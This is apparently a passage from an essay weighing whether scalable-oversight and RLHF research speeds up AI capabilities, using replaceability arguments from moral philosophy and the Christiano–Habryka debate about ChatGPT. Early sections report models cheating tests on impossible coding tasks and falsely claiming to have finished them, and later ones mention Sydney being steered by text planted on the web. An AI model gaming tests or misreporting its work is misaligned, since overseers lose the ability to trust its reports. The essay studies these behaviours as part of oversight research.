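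Bowkis and colleagues consider two remedies, scalable oversight and training on easier tasks in the hope that the skill carries over to harder ones. They find gaps in existing oversight methods. A safety assessment can be divided into smaller questions, but these can include how much a given experiment reveals about the next agent, and experts may disagree about that too. Dividing the work still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. However, the answers are probabilities that depend on one another, and neither debate nor the other established methods have a satisfactory way to recombine them. Better oversight therefore wouldn't be enough unless it also solved that problem.

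### How much AI work people can still check

AI already produces some kinds of work in larger quantities than people can review, including the code changes that OpenAI's reviewer examines and the proofs that automated checks scored late in the training of DeepSeekMath-V2. Qualified people could have judged many of the individual items, but they would have needed far more time. The researchers of 2016 had this shortage of time in mind, though on a much smaller scale.

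There is less evidence that AI work is already too difficult for people to check. Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false mathematical proofs, and results from system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. The evaluators knew the tasks were impossible, so they could recognise a false claim of success. The figures don't show how often a reviewer would be deceived in ordinary work, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

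They propose ways to find out when that stops being true. One is to take finished research projects that a model has not seen, ask people outside the field to solve them with the model's help, and compare their answers with the known results. Another is to have one AI hide errors in a collection of papers and ask people to find them with AI help. Either experiment would measure where the boundary lies for some tasks, which would be a better basis for Krueger's limit than how competent people feel.

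Any such limit would also have to hold despite companies' plans to automate alignment research. In the early stage that Bowkis and colleagues describe, people choose the research directions and put together the safety assessment, while agents do narrower work such as building tests. In the later stage, agents propose the research and increasingly write the assessment, and people review the results much as a funding body reviews the results of a grant. AI would then be working well past Krueger's limit, on the question of whether people can trust the next AI.

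Carlsmith expects companies to put a lot of effort into judging difficult work, because they need to for product design, business strategy and medical research as well as for safety. He therefore calls scalable oversight "clearly central to capabilities research". He takes some comfort from this, since alignment researchers would not have to solve the whole problem alone. The same incentives are an obstacle to Krueger's proposal, because a company that learns to judge an AI's business strategy has a strong reason to let the AI set its strategy.

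## How the "someone else will" argument works

Companies have commercial incentives to develop scalable oversight, so if a safety researcher refuses to work on it, someone else may do it instead. Krueger argues that this is the remaining excuse for research that mostly adds capability. Philosophers have debated the same excuse for about fifty years, usually using jobs as examples.

### The scientist in the weapons laboratory

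The philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" includes the case of a scientist who can take a job developing chemical weapons. She thinks it would be better if nobody did such work, but she knows that someone else will take the job if she turns it down. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, Glover defended the view that only consequences matter in such cases. On that view, if taking the job makes no difference, it isn't wrong to take it.

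But Glover thought people are often wrong when they claim to make no difference. One cause is what he called a size illusion. People see that a donation won't end a famine and conclude that it won't matter to anyone, although it may save somebody's life. A researcher makes the same mistake if she reasons that powerful AI is coming anyway, so a paper that brings it a week closer has no effect. Her decision may also influence what other people do, as at Krueger's tipping points.

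Glover also considered that, if the excuse became popular, people could use it to rationalise terrible behaviour on poor evidence that the harm would have happened anyway. One solution is to keep the principle secret from most people, which philosophers call esoteric morality. That would be hard now in AI research, where people already discuss the excuse on public forums. It would be more practical to ask anyone who uses it who the replacement is and what that person would do.

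### Careers that do harm

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2013) used replaceability to compare careers. He imagined Sophie, a graduate who could work as a doctor for a charity in a poor country. If she would save ten lives a week and the next-best applicant would save nine, she saves only one extra life a week by taking the job. She could instead earn $150,000 a year in another job and donate $100,000 of it. If she turned down the well-paid job, someone else would take it but would probably donate very little.

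MacAskill then applied this reasoning to jobs that do harm. If Sophie turns down a job as an engineer at a petrochemical company, another engineer will take it and the company will probably emit just as much carbon dioxide. Sophie might find ways to cut emissions, because she cares about the harm. Nobody is worse off if she takes the job, and her donations make some people better off. MacAskill argued that if the people climate change hurts most knew all this, they would ask her to take it.

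He compared her to Jim, a character invented by the philosopher Bernard Williams. A captain is about to shoot twenty villagers, but will free nineteen if Jim shoots one. MacAskill thinks Jim should shoot and points out that Williams agreed. Williams objected only that utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on welfare, makes the choice look too easy.

The reasoning is harder to apply when replacing one person with another changes who suffers. A trader who speculates on wheat may make food prices less stable for poor people, and her replacement would make different trades that hurt different people. MacAskill compares a trader who does at least as much harm as her replacement to a pilot who bombs an ammunition factory to end a war sooner, knowing that some civilians will die. The harm is an unintended side effect, but it still counts for more than an equal benefit. MacAskill thinks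 it would be wrong to kill 100 civilians to save 101 others. The trader would therefore need to do much more good with her donations than harm with her trades. He also sets aside jobs such as hit man or concentration camp guard, for which he thinks the objections are too strong.

AI research resembles the trader's case more than the engineer's, because a new method can change which systems companies build and whom those systems harm. Scalable oversight research differs from both cases because the same results produce the safety benefit and the capability gain. The engineer does harm through her work and good by donating from her salary, so a replacement would reproduce the harm but not the donations. Anyone who would have found the oversight results in the researcher's place would have produced much of both effects.

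### The chain of replacements

Comparing a worker only with the person who would otherwise have the job leaves out what that person does instead. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, called this two-person comparison the Simple Analysis. He criticised it for ignoring the Iteration Effect, in which the displaced person takes another job, displaces someone there, and so on. His Sophisticated Analysis adds up the effects of every step.

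Suppose Ana takes a job studying debate at an AI company. She adds 10 units of safety, and Ben, the runner-up, would have added 8, so her impact under the Simple Analysis is 2. Ben then takes a job studying how models work internally, where he does 1 unit more good than Chloe would have done. Chloe joins a team that makes chatbots more capable, filling a job that would otherwise have stayed empty, and does 4 units of harm. The total effect of Ana's decision is 2 + 1 − 4 = −1. If Chloe had found another safety job, the total could easily have been larger than 2.

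Long chains of replacements quickly become impossible to follow. In *Replaceability* (2013), Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the papers on debate and iterated amplification, suggested looking at the labour force as a whole. Someone who chooses work partly for its effects on other people slightly changes the mix of money and values that the labour force will work for, and so which jobs get done. On this view, a researcher who refuses capabilities work has some effect even if the employer fills her post the next day, because the employer has one fewer person to choose from.

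Economists have a simple model of the size of that effect. A newcomer to a field pushes wages down a little, so employers create some jobs and some other workers leave. If a given fall in wages creates d jobs and drives out s workers, the newcomer adds d/(d + s) jobs on average. With d = 1 and s = 4, she adds 0.2 jobs, and the other 0.8 would have existed without her. The 0.8 is a replacement rate, the share of an effect that would occur anyway.

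*What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses this model to estimate tentatively how many jobs a newcomer adds to a field. The figure is probably below 0.5 in banking or consultancy, where people can easily move to other fields. It may be between 0.5 and 1 in charity work, because people who want to work for charities are less likely to leave when pay falls. It is close to 1 in very specialised roles that employers struggle to fill, and close to 0 where a regulator fixes the number of posts. Economists rarely have the data to check such figures for a single field.

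The idea's supporters later gave it less weight. A contributor to the discussion of Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* thought the job market reduced a worker's impact by a factor of roughly 0.2 to 0.8, not enough to make her direct contribution negligible. In *‘Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, Todd (2015) wrote that when someone turns down a skilled job, the employer often leaves it empty because it can't find a suitable substitute.

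Scalable oversight research takes skill, which is a reason to doubt that someone else will always do it. But in a dispute about research, how often someone else would make the same discovery matters more than how often someone else would fill the job. If an AI company can't fill Ana's post, it may still get her method six months later, when a rival publishes it.

### Replacing the benefit as well as the harm

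The doctor's case shows replaceability reducing the credit for doing good, and the engineer's case shows it reducing the blame for doing harm. A project that does both needs both calculations. Let b be its safety benefit and c its capability harm, measured in the same units, and let r_b and r_c be their replacement rates. If the researcher does the project, the result is b − c. If she doesn't, other people still produce r_b·b of the benefit and r_c·c of the harm. Her net effect is the difference between the two outcomes:

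net effect = (1 − r_b)b − (1 − r_c)c.

Take a project with b = 10 and c = 14, which would do more harm than good if nobody else could do it.

| Benefit that would occur anyway (r_b) | Harm that would occur anyway (r_c) | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | +3.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | −6.0 |

When both rates are 0.9, the researcher is responsible for 1 unit of benefit and 1.4 units of harm, a net effect of −0.4. Multiplying the benefit and the harm by the same fraction makes the net effect smaller but cannot change its sign. So if "someone else will do it" applies equally to everything the project produces, it shows that the project does little harm on balance, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to do the project.

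A defender of scalable oversight needs the case in the third row, where others would reproduce 90% of the capability gain but only half of the safety gain. The researcher then adds 5 units of benefit and 1.4 of harm, for a net effect of +3.6. This case could arise if companies would build AI critics to sell better coding tools but would not test them against a model that hides its mistakes.

In the last row, discounting for replaceability makes the project look worse. Perhaps universities would develop the same safety tests anyway, but only this researcher has enough computing power to show companies how to train a stronger model with them. In that case, her work would mostly add harm.

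Small differences in the rates matter a great deal when both are high. If r_c is 0.9, the project does more good than harm only when r_b is below 0.86. Others doing "most of it anyway" could mean an r_b above or below 0.86, and I doubt many people can estimate the rates to within four percentage points.

MacAskill's view that harm counts for more than an equal benefit makes the test stricter. If harm that would not otherwise have happened counts double, the second row falls from −0.4 to −1.8 and the third from +3.6 to +2.2. The third row becomes negative only if such harm counts more than about three and a half times as much as benefit.

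### If companies will do it anyway

One commenter under *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* expected others to do this research and concluded that safety researchers should leave it to them. In the commenter's view, as models become more competent, companies seeking profit will want to train them beyond human level, and finding ways to do that will be their researchers' main task. Safety researchers could meanwhile choose work that helps capabilities less. The commenter complained that the alignment teams with the most computing power were mostly working on scalable oversight.

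The commenter did make an exception for superhuman supervision of particular things connected with human values, such as judging people's wellbeing. Companies may be less interested in that than in what the commenter called "vanilla accuracy".

Krueger and this commenter make much the same prediction. Krueger allows that it may excuse the research, because others would cause the harm anyway, while the commenter takes it as a reason to do something else, because others would produce the benefit anyway. The formula includes both effects. If r_b is 0.9, the project in the table adds only 1 unit of benefit, before subtracting the harm. A project on judging wellbeing might offer just 4 units of benefit, but if it adds no capability and others would do only 30% of it, the researcher adds 2.8. She would do more good by changing projects, for the same reason that Sophie would do more good by leaving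 the charity job to the next applicant.

The comment's argument is weaker for work that companies would leave undone. A company that pursues accuracy will probably reproduce the capability gain from better judging, which makes r_c high. But it may still neglect work that matters only for safety, such as checking whether a judge can withstand deliberate deception. In that case r_b is lower, and the net effect of +3.6 in the table is higher than the 2.8 from the wellbeing project. The commenter would need to show that companies will also do the safety work in time.

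Another commenter wrote that "sometimes, if you don't, someone else really will". Krueger replied that he was ambivalent about the replaceability arguments. Ambivalence seems right to me for the general claim, since so much depends on which part of the work someone else would do.

### Doing the work earlier or differently

Even if someone else would eventually do the work, they would rarely do it at the same time. The first commenter expected companies to start working on superhuman supervision once it became more tractable. Until then, safety researchers might be working on it largely by themselves, and their main effect would be to make the results available sooner.

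The formula can express this in months. Suppose the benefit and the harm of a method each build up evenly over the next H months. The researcher brings the safety benefit forward by t_b months and the capability gain forward by t_c months. Her net effect is then

(b/H)t_b − (c/H)t_c.

This is the earlier formula with 1 − r_b = t_b/H and 1 − r_c = t_c/H. Over five years, or 60 months, a replacement rate of 0.9 means she gets the result six months before anyone else would. If she brings both effects forward by six months, the project with b = 10 and c = 14 again has a net effect of −0.4. If others would have taken 30 months to reproduce the safety benefit but six to reproduce the capability gain, the net effect is +3.6.

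Some months matter more than others, because safety knowledge protects against more if it comes early. If powerful AI arrives sooner, everyone else also has less time to prepare for it. The LessWrong post *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* lists work that needs this time, including campaigning for a pause in AI development, raising money for new alignment techniques and building technology to verify how others use their computing power.

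Suppose a project makes a safety tool and a dangerous kind of AI each arrive three months sooner. People get no extra time to use the tool before the AI arrives, and slower projects lose three months. If the tool instead arrives nine months sooner and the AI three, people gain six months to use the tool, but slower projects still lose three. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the tool can do and how much the slower projects would have achieved in the time they lost.

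The same post points out a tension in how people defend selectively improving abilities such as philosophical reasoning, the kind of work Greenblatt favours. The point is not about scalable oversight in particular. Supporters are often confident that progress on these abilities is feasible and that companies are neglecting it. But when someone raises the effect on capabilities, they reply that companies have already spent billions and found all the easy improvements. It is hard to believe both if the same abilities are useful for safety research and for AI development in general. In the formula, this means claiming a low r_b and a high r_c for what may be a single discovery.

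A defender could answer that the discovery can be split into parts. For example, companies might already know how to use a critic in training but have no good way to measure when it misleads people. A researcher who works only on the measurement could more plausibly claim an unequal discount than one who makes the critic stronger. She could also reduce c by keeping her improved judge out of training.

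But people can also misjudge which results will stay narrow. The LessWrong post cites "let's think step by step", an instruction that users could add to a question to get better reasoning from a model. It looked like a minor trick, but according to the post, it generalised widely and led to the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The post does not claim that all such research does more harm than good, but argues that other work, such as stopping models from recognising safety tests, looks equally promising and less risky.

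### Complicity

Some people would refuse the weapons job even if they were sure a worse scientist would take it. One reason is complicity, which means knowingly contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. A getaway driver shares the blame for a robbery even if a second driver was waiting to take his place, because he still knowingly helped.

If a company does wrong by training AI for tasks that nobody can judge, a researcher who builds the AI judge for that training takes part in the wrong. A replacement rate of 0.9 does not make her only a tenth as complicit. This charge of complicity depends on the company doing wrong, which someone who rejects Krueger's limit on tasks need not accept. It is also much stronger against an employee who installs the judge than against an academic who publishes an experiment on how people follow debates.

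MacAskill argues that anyone who objects to working for a harmful organisation has to explain why people rightly admire Oskar Schindler. Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis, which looks like clear complicity, but he used the money to save 1,200 Jews and ran the factories less efficiently than a replacement would have.

I think complicity can pass this test if it is one reason among several and not an absolute ban. Saving 1,200 people was worth a great deal of involvement with the Nazis. Schindler's example is less helpful to a researcher at an AI company, because he held back the harmful work and she is usually trying to make her method perform as well as possible. She would need to point to a large benefit that depends on her being there.

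### Integrity

In this debate, integrity means acting on one's deepest moral commitments. Bernard Williams gave the example of George, who opposes chemical weapons but could take a job at a factory that makes them. If George refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the work far more enthusiastically. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to refuse. Glover discussed Williams's argument as the "Solzhenitsyn principle", after the Russian novelist who urged people not to let lies enter the world through them.

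MacAskill accepts that George has this reason but doubts that it applies to many people choosing careers. Some have no commitment against the work, and young people may still be deciding what their commitments are. Others may misunderstand their commitments. A climate campaigner might hate the idea of joining an oil company because such companies harm the environment. MacAskill thinks that if she could do more for the climate by joining one and giving away her salary, integrity requires her to revise her dislike of the job.

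MacAskill gives Friedrich Engels as an example. Engels hated working in a capitalist family firm, but he did it to support Karl Marx's research and printing. MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have.

The answer depends on what the researcher is committed to. A researcher who wants as little dangerous AI in the world as possible can work on scalable oversight with a clear conscience if the formula gives a positive result. Another may be committed to not building systems that act beyond human judgement, even if others do. Because that commitment is about her own conduct, she isn't making a factual mistake if better consequences don't change her mind. Her case is also harder than that of Engels, because he disliked his work but spent the money he earned from it on something else, while she objects to the results of her own research.

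MacAskill separates this from the practical risk that people who take jobs they dislike will burn out or gradually adopt their colleagues' values. A safety researcher at an AI company might stop caring whether her critic makes models safer once everyone around her is pleased that it makes the models better at coding. That would lower b, so the risk belongs in the formula. MacAskill suggests that people publicly declare their intentions beforehand, so that abandoning them would be embarrassing.

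### What a group does together

Replacement rates describe one decision at a time, so they can hide the combined effect of many people's decisions. Suppose five teams could each develop the project in the table, and any one of them would do it if the others stopped. Each team's replacement rate is 1, so each can truthfully say that its own refusal would change nothing. But the replacement rate for the five together is 0, because if they all refused, neither the 10 units of benefit nor the 14 units of harm would occur.

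A blog post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre raises a similar problem for MacAskill. It quotes a former Wall Street worker called Allen, who asked how much everyone in the mortgage securitisation industry would have to give to charity to undo the harm they caused, and answered, "More than they have ever made." MacAskill could correctly reply that one trader's decision would not have stopped the whole industry, but every other trader could have said the same.

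One solution is to hold each team responsible for an equal share of what the group does. In the example, each team would be responsible for 2 units of benefit and 2.8 of harm, a net effect of −0.8. Glover used a related idea for harms too small to notice. He imagined 100 bandits who each take one bean from each of 100 villagers. No villager notices the loss of a single bean, but each loses a lunch of 100 beans. Glover thought each bandit was responsible for the harm of taking one lunch, since each had taken 100 beans in total.

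But no one replaces a bandit who stays at home, so the villagers keep 100 more beans between them. If one AI team stops, another finishes the project. Glover's principle therefore shows that small harms count, but not that a team does wrong when its refusal would change nothing. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), an earlier version of the course notes, also records a student's doubt about applying the principle to large groups, since each driver's share of the pollution in Los Angeles may be too small to prove that any driver has acted wrongly.

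Asking "What if everyone did it?" does not settle the matter either. Glover objected that the answer depends on how one describes the act. For example, a researcher who improves AI judges could also be keeping them out of training. It might be dangerous if every safety researcher improved AI judges, but much less so if they all also kept the judges out of training.

Fairness is a different reason to refuse. Glover thought that someone who stops helping to push a car is unfair to the others, who then have to push harder, but that someone who doesn't vote adds nothing to anyone's work. The Pomona notes object that not doing your part can be unfair even when it burdens nobody. If the notes are right, a team that agreed with the other four not to build the judge would wrong them by building it anyway, even if it knew that one of them was about to break the agreement.

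## Whether others would have done the work: RLHF and later methods

Nobody can observe a replacement rate directly, because it depends on what would have happened if someone had stayed out of a field. The next best evidence comes from cases where people have recorded who did the work, why, and what the alternatives were, and RLHF is the most fully documented of these. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work at OpenAI, defended that work in an essay in January 2023, the same month as Krueger's post, and critics disputed his account in the comments.

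### Why Christiano worked on RLHF

Christiano wrote that since 2015 he had thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people, perhaps with AI help, to judge a system's actions by their likely consequences and train it towards the best ones. He expected problems with this approach because consequences are hard to judge, and because an AI might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to stop. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more boring reasons, so they took little interest in how it might eventually fail. Many alignment researchers also thought it was impractical. He worked on RLHF partly to get people working on the deeper problems, for which he already had ideas such as iterated amplification.

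Christiano joined OpenAI full time in 2017. He considered using simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. The first project went surprisingly well, though an early attempt with language models looked too weak to pursue. In 2018 Irving set up a larger team, wanting to start with RLHF and go on to debate. The team finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019. Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over. The team improved the method until it seemed ready for products. Leike succeeded Christiano at the start of 2021.

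The people who built RLHF at OpenAI saw it as a first step towards scalable oversight, and Christiano still thinks they were right to build it. He argues that debate and recursive reward modelling also need a way to train a model from a limited number of judgments, and that researchers can learn more about how RLHF fails by building it than by arguing about it. He also thought few outsiders would care about a speculative flaw in a method that nobody had tried.

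In the comments, Christiano admitted that he had misjudged the timing. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and was off by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the follow-up work did badly even with the full GPT-3 and seems to have started working only later. He considered this the most compelling argument that his work had little impact, because safety researchers could have waited for others to build RLHF and meanwhile worked on something better suited to small models. They gained a head start but could do little with it for much of that time.

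### How much ChatGPT sped things up

Critics say that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that cruder fixes could deal with many obvious problems. As RLHF became more commercially valuable, it also became more certain that companies would build it.

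He compared avoiding RLHF to slow AI down to opposing improvements to the tax code so that people will resent taxes more. He also expected much of the delay to be made up later, since people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest faster once they noticed their mistake. One commenter replied that the delay would still be worthwhile if people then agreed not to rush.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found Christiano's view hard to understand so soon after the success of ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value.

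Christiano objected that ChatGPT had mostly revealed abilities the public had overlooked, and that people would have noticed them by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. On this view, ChatGPT brought investment forward, and its effect should be measured by how much money was invested earlier and how much earlier. He also thought that if Habryka's way of assigning credit were applied to GPT-3, Google's decisions and everything else that influenced investment, the total would be far too large.

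Habryka then checked his estimate another way. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion and guessed that it could vary by about half from year to year, with half of that variation depending on which products succeeded. Products would then account for $50–125 billion of variation, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20% of that. Another commenter thought the total was inflated and guessed that the major companies would together spend closer to $50 billion.

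The large total brought the two men closer to agreement. Once Christiano realised how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he said he could probably accept an increase of 2–5%. He also corrected his earlier point about assigning credit. The variances of independent causes add up, so if investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred causes could each shift it by $10 billion (100 × 10² = 100²).

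Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much the extra investment would speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Christiano guessed that 2–5% more investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. Habryka thought ChatGPT's share of the money would speed up AGI three to five times as much per dollar, because more of it would go directly into building AGI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made an enormous difference to the AGI race.

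| Whose guess | What brought powerful AI forward | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

These are all personal guesses. Christiano added the guess about his own work in a footnote long after publishing the essay, and called it wild. He guessed that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, which would put him among the hundred people who accelerated it most, but not the top ten. Habryka later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, after UBS estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users within two months.

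The estimate of "a few days" is for a person's work and the estimate of "8–16 weeks" is for a product, so they aren't rival answers to the same question. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, or 4–8 weeks. If 90% of that would have happened anyway because OpenAI or a rival would have trained a chatbot by other means, RLHF accounts for only about three to six days. Two people who agree about ChatGPT's effect could therefore differ tenfold on RLHF's, depending on how much of it they think would have happened anyway.

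Habryka also worried that ChatGPT had brought more companies into the race. He considered Google and Microsoft much less careful than the existing AGI companies and expected their involvement to make regulation harder. Another commenter thought Google and Microsoft might welcome regulation that hurt smaller competitors, and that a sudden run of AI breakthroughs could make the public more willing to support regulation.

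### Whether simpler training would have been enough

Without RLHF, OpenAI would probably have used supervised tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. Two of its models allow a rough comparison: text-davinci-002, trained to imitate answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF and released a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen direct comparisons in which the newer model had a real but modest advantage. He thought a ChatGPT trained on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, because that advantage mattered less than giving the public easy access to a model built for conversation.

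In a separate discussion, another commenter pointed out that developers could already use a version of GPT-3.5 that followed instructions, and that it had caused no such excitement. Several groups were also working on instruction tuning around the same time as OpenAI. But someone who had tested text-davinci-002 in small Turing tests, where a model tries to pass as human, found its dialogue unimpressive and noticed that ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out.

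The comparison has two weaknesses. OpenAI may have changed other things between the models, including the training data. Text-davinci-002 also depended on human ratings, because reviewers chose which answers it would imitate. A company with no interest in human feedback might therefore have built something worse.

Average quality may also be the wrong thing to compare. One commenter guessed that RLHF only modestly improves a model's good answers but does more to prevent bad ones, which companies care about when deciding whether to release a product. A possible example came soon after, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that if Gwern was right, the next best technology had led to a commercially unviable product, so RLHF had mattered a great deal.

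Sydney is weak evidence for this, because how it was trained was a guess and because it could search the web, where some users planted text to try to steer it. Another commenter thought Microsoft had done a poor job, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had RLHF. Habryka accepted that bad data might be the explanation but was sceptical. He was willing to bet that Sydney would still make far worse errors than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to fix it with supervised training alone.

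The example does show that a hasty substitute for RLHF can fail in public. A careful substitute would have taken longer. If it would have taken another six months, RLHF brought a usable chatbot forward by six months, which is a much smaller effect than making one possible.

### Who would have replaced them

Christiano thought someone else would probably have developed RLHF. He believed that John Schulman's team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT. Schulman worked on reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, so Christiano expected that he would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway.

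Habryka found the example unconvincing because Schulman was also motivated by safety. He thought Schulman would not have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this because he believed Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka said he would be more impressed by RLHF teams elsewhere that owed little to Christiano's influence. He did not count Anthropic, because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

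The best-known systems of the time don't settle whether others would have done the work. *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023), a report from MIT, listed three prominent applications of RLHF: ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and DeepMind's Sparrow. Irving had gone to DeepMind after starting OpenAI's work on RLHF with language models, so DeepMind wasn't clearly the independent team Habryka wanted.

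If a single safety researcher had left OpenAI in 2018, a colleague would probably have carried on the work. Safety researchers as a group would have been harder to replace, because if all of them had refused, the work would have fallen to people who mostly thought it impractical. Christiano's remark about Schulman is evidence that Christiano himself was easy to replace, but it is much weaker evidence about the group.

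Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if others would have done it anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano rejected both claims. He replied that doing something sooner or differently matters, and that this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. He also said that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits before the work as a whole can be called harmful.

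Habryka recalled earlier arguments in which RLHF researchers had told him that the work might well not happen without them, and that it could not be very valuable commercially because otherwise more capabilities researchers would already be doing it. Christiano said he had never thought RLHF would go undone. If Habryka is right about ChatGPT, those researchers were wrong to infer from commercial neglect that RLHF had little commercial value. Companies can neglect a valuable method for years because nobody has yet shown them that it works.

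### Nielsen's criticism

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argued more broadly in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) that "practical alignment work is extremely accelerationist". He thought that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot notorious for offensive messages, AI would still be getting only minor mentions in the newspapers. He compared alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off, which are part of what makes the weapons a threat because nobody would build bombs that exploded at random.

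He concluded that most concrete alignment work is capabilities work, and that Christiano had only partly faced up to how much his own work would hasten the development of dangerous systems. But he did not tell researchers to stop. He described a dilemma: practical work may be the only way to learn how to build safe AI, but it also speeds up an outcome that is almost certainly bad.

By 2025 he was more critical. In *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), he argued that superintelligent AI is dangerous mainly because of the power it gives whoever has it, such as the power to design a pandemic virus. Making an AI obey its owner doesn't remove that danger, and militaries or criminals can adapt the techniques that make chatbots polite. He called alignment "market-supplied safety", because companies pay for it to keep customers and governments happy. They have much less reason to pay for stopping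 dangerous technologies from spreading. He suggested that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere, especially in governance and defence.

RLHF was Nielsen's main example, but the idea of market-supplied safety weakens part of his case. If companies will pay for alignment regardless of what safety researchers do, a researcher who joins them adds little to the acceleration. Yet Nielsen believes, though he very much hopes he is wrong, that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely. This can be true only if their work made a real difference.

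Both claims could be true of different periods, if the market began to demand RLHF only after Christiano and his colleagues had shown that it worked. If the market will now supply such work anyway, that is less a reason to blame someone who joins a company than a reason for them to work on something else. The comparison with Tay shows only that companies needed some way to make chatbots behave, and they might have found one other than RLHF.

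### Where the newer judges came from

In 2025 and 2026, researchers developed several methods of judging AI output that resemble scalable oversight. The origins of these methods are a second source of evidence about whether others would have done the safety researchers' work. They probably would have if a company developed such a method without help from safety research. But if the company hired safety researchers or borrowed from their papers, the method might not have existed without those researchers.

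OpenAI's code reviewer is a successor to the critics that McAleese and colleagues built to help people supervise AI. Its popularity with programmers shows that safety research can turn into a product, but it doesn't show that anyone would have built it without that research.

DeepSeek's trained proof checker looks more independent. The company played no part in the early work on RLHF, and its researchers wanted to make models better at mathematics. They needed a checker because written proofs can't be graded against an answer key, and they had a practical reason to train a second one because the first had a loophole. They could have arrived at this design without knowing anything about debate or AI critics.

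But the checker also uses the central component of RLHF, a model that learns to predict human scores. So the checker is fairly good evidence that companies will reinvent parts of scalable oversight once RLHF exists, but no evidence that they would have invented RLHF.

Rubric-based rewards, the checklists described earlier, can be traced to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program gives an answer 1 if it passes a definite check, such as matching the answer key, and 0 if it doesn't. Gunjal and colleagues showed that this is a special case of their method, in which the checklist has a single item, whether the answer matches the key. With more items, an answer can earn part of the reward. If a checklist for lease summaries gives a weight of 3 to mentioning the repair clause and 1 to stating the deposit, a summary that states only the deposit earns 1/4 of the reward.

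*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives a similar history. It begins with the success of automatic checking in mathematics and programming, which requires a known right answer. It also mentions a second source, the rubrics that experts wrote to test models on open-ended writing, replicating research and professional reasoning. On this account, rubric rewards grew out of efforts to train and measure performance. Like rubrics, iterated amplification breaks a hard question into easier ones, but teachers' marking schemes do this too, so the similarity is poor evidence that rubric rewards borrowed from iterated amplification.

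Many groups now work on these methods. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes how researchers use rubrics to train models on open-ended tasks and to improve training where answer keys exist. A rubric can penalise faulty reasoning in a mathematical solution whose final answer is right. One system in the survey, QuRL, draws the criteria for each question from material on the web. The methods have also spread well beyond the large AI companies. Bansal, Amer and colleagues wrote *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) for a conference on AI in finance.

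The "universal verifier" that journalists reported at OpenAI is harder to trace. According to those reports, a language model grades another model's answers using various sources, which lets OpenAI use reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to check. A forum writer who connected it with OpenAI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad found it underwhelming because it seemed to be just a language model used as a judge. The writer acknowledged that the journalists might have misunderstood, and the technical details were unclear.

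It may descend from OpenAI's 2024 prover-verifier work on making solutions easier to check, which had an oversight purpose. The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other* reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when assessing solutions from a model trained only to be correct. Another forum commenter thought the verifier sounded like a form of debate in which one model estimates the probability that each part of another's argument is true.

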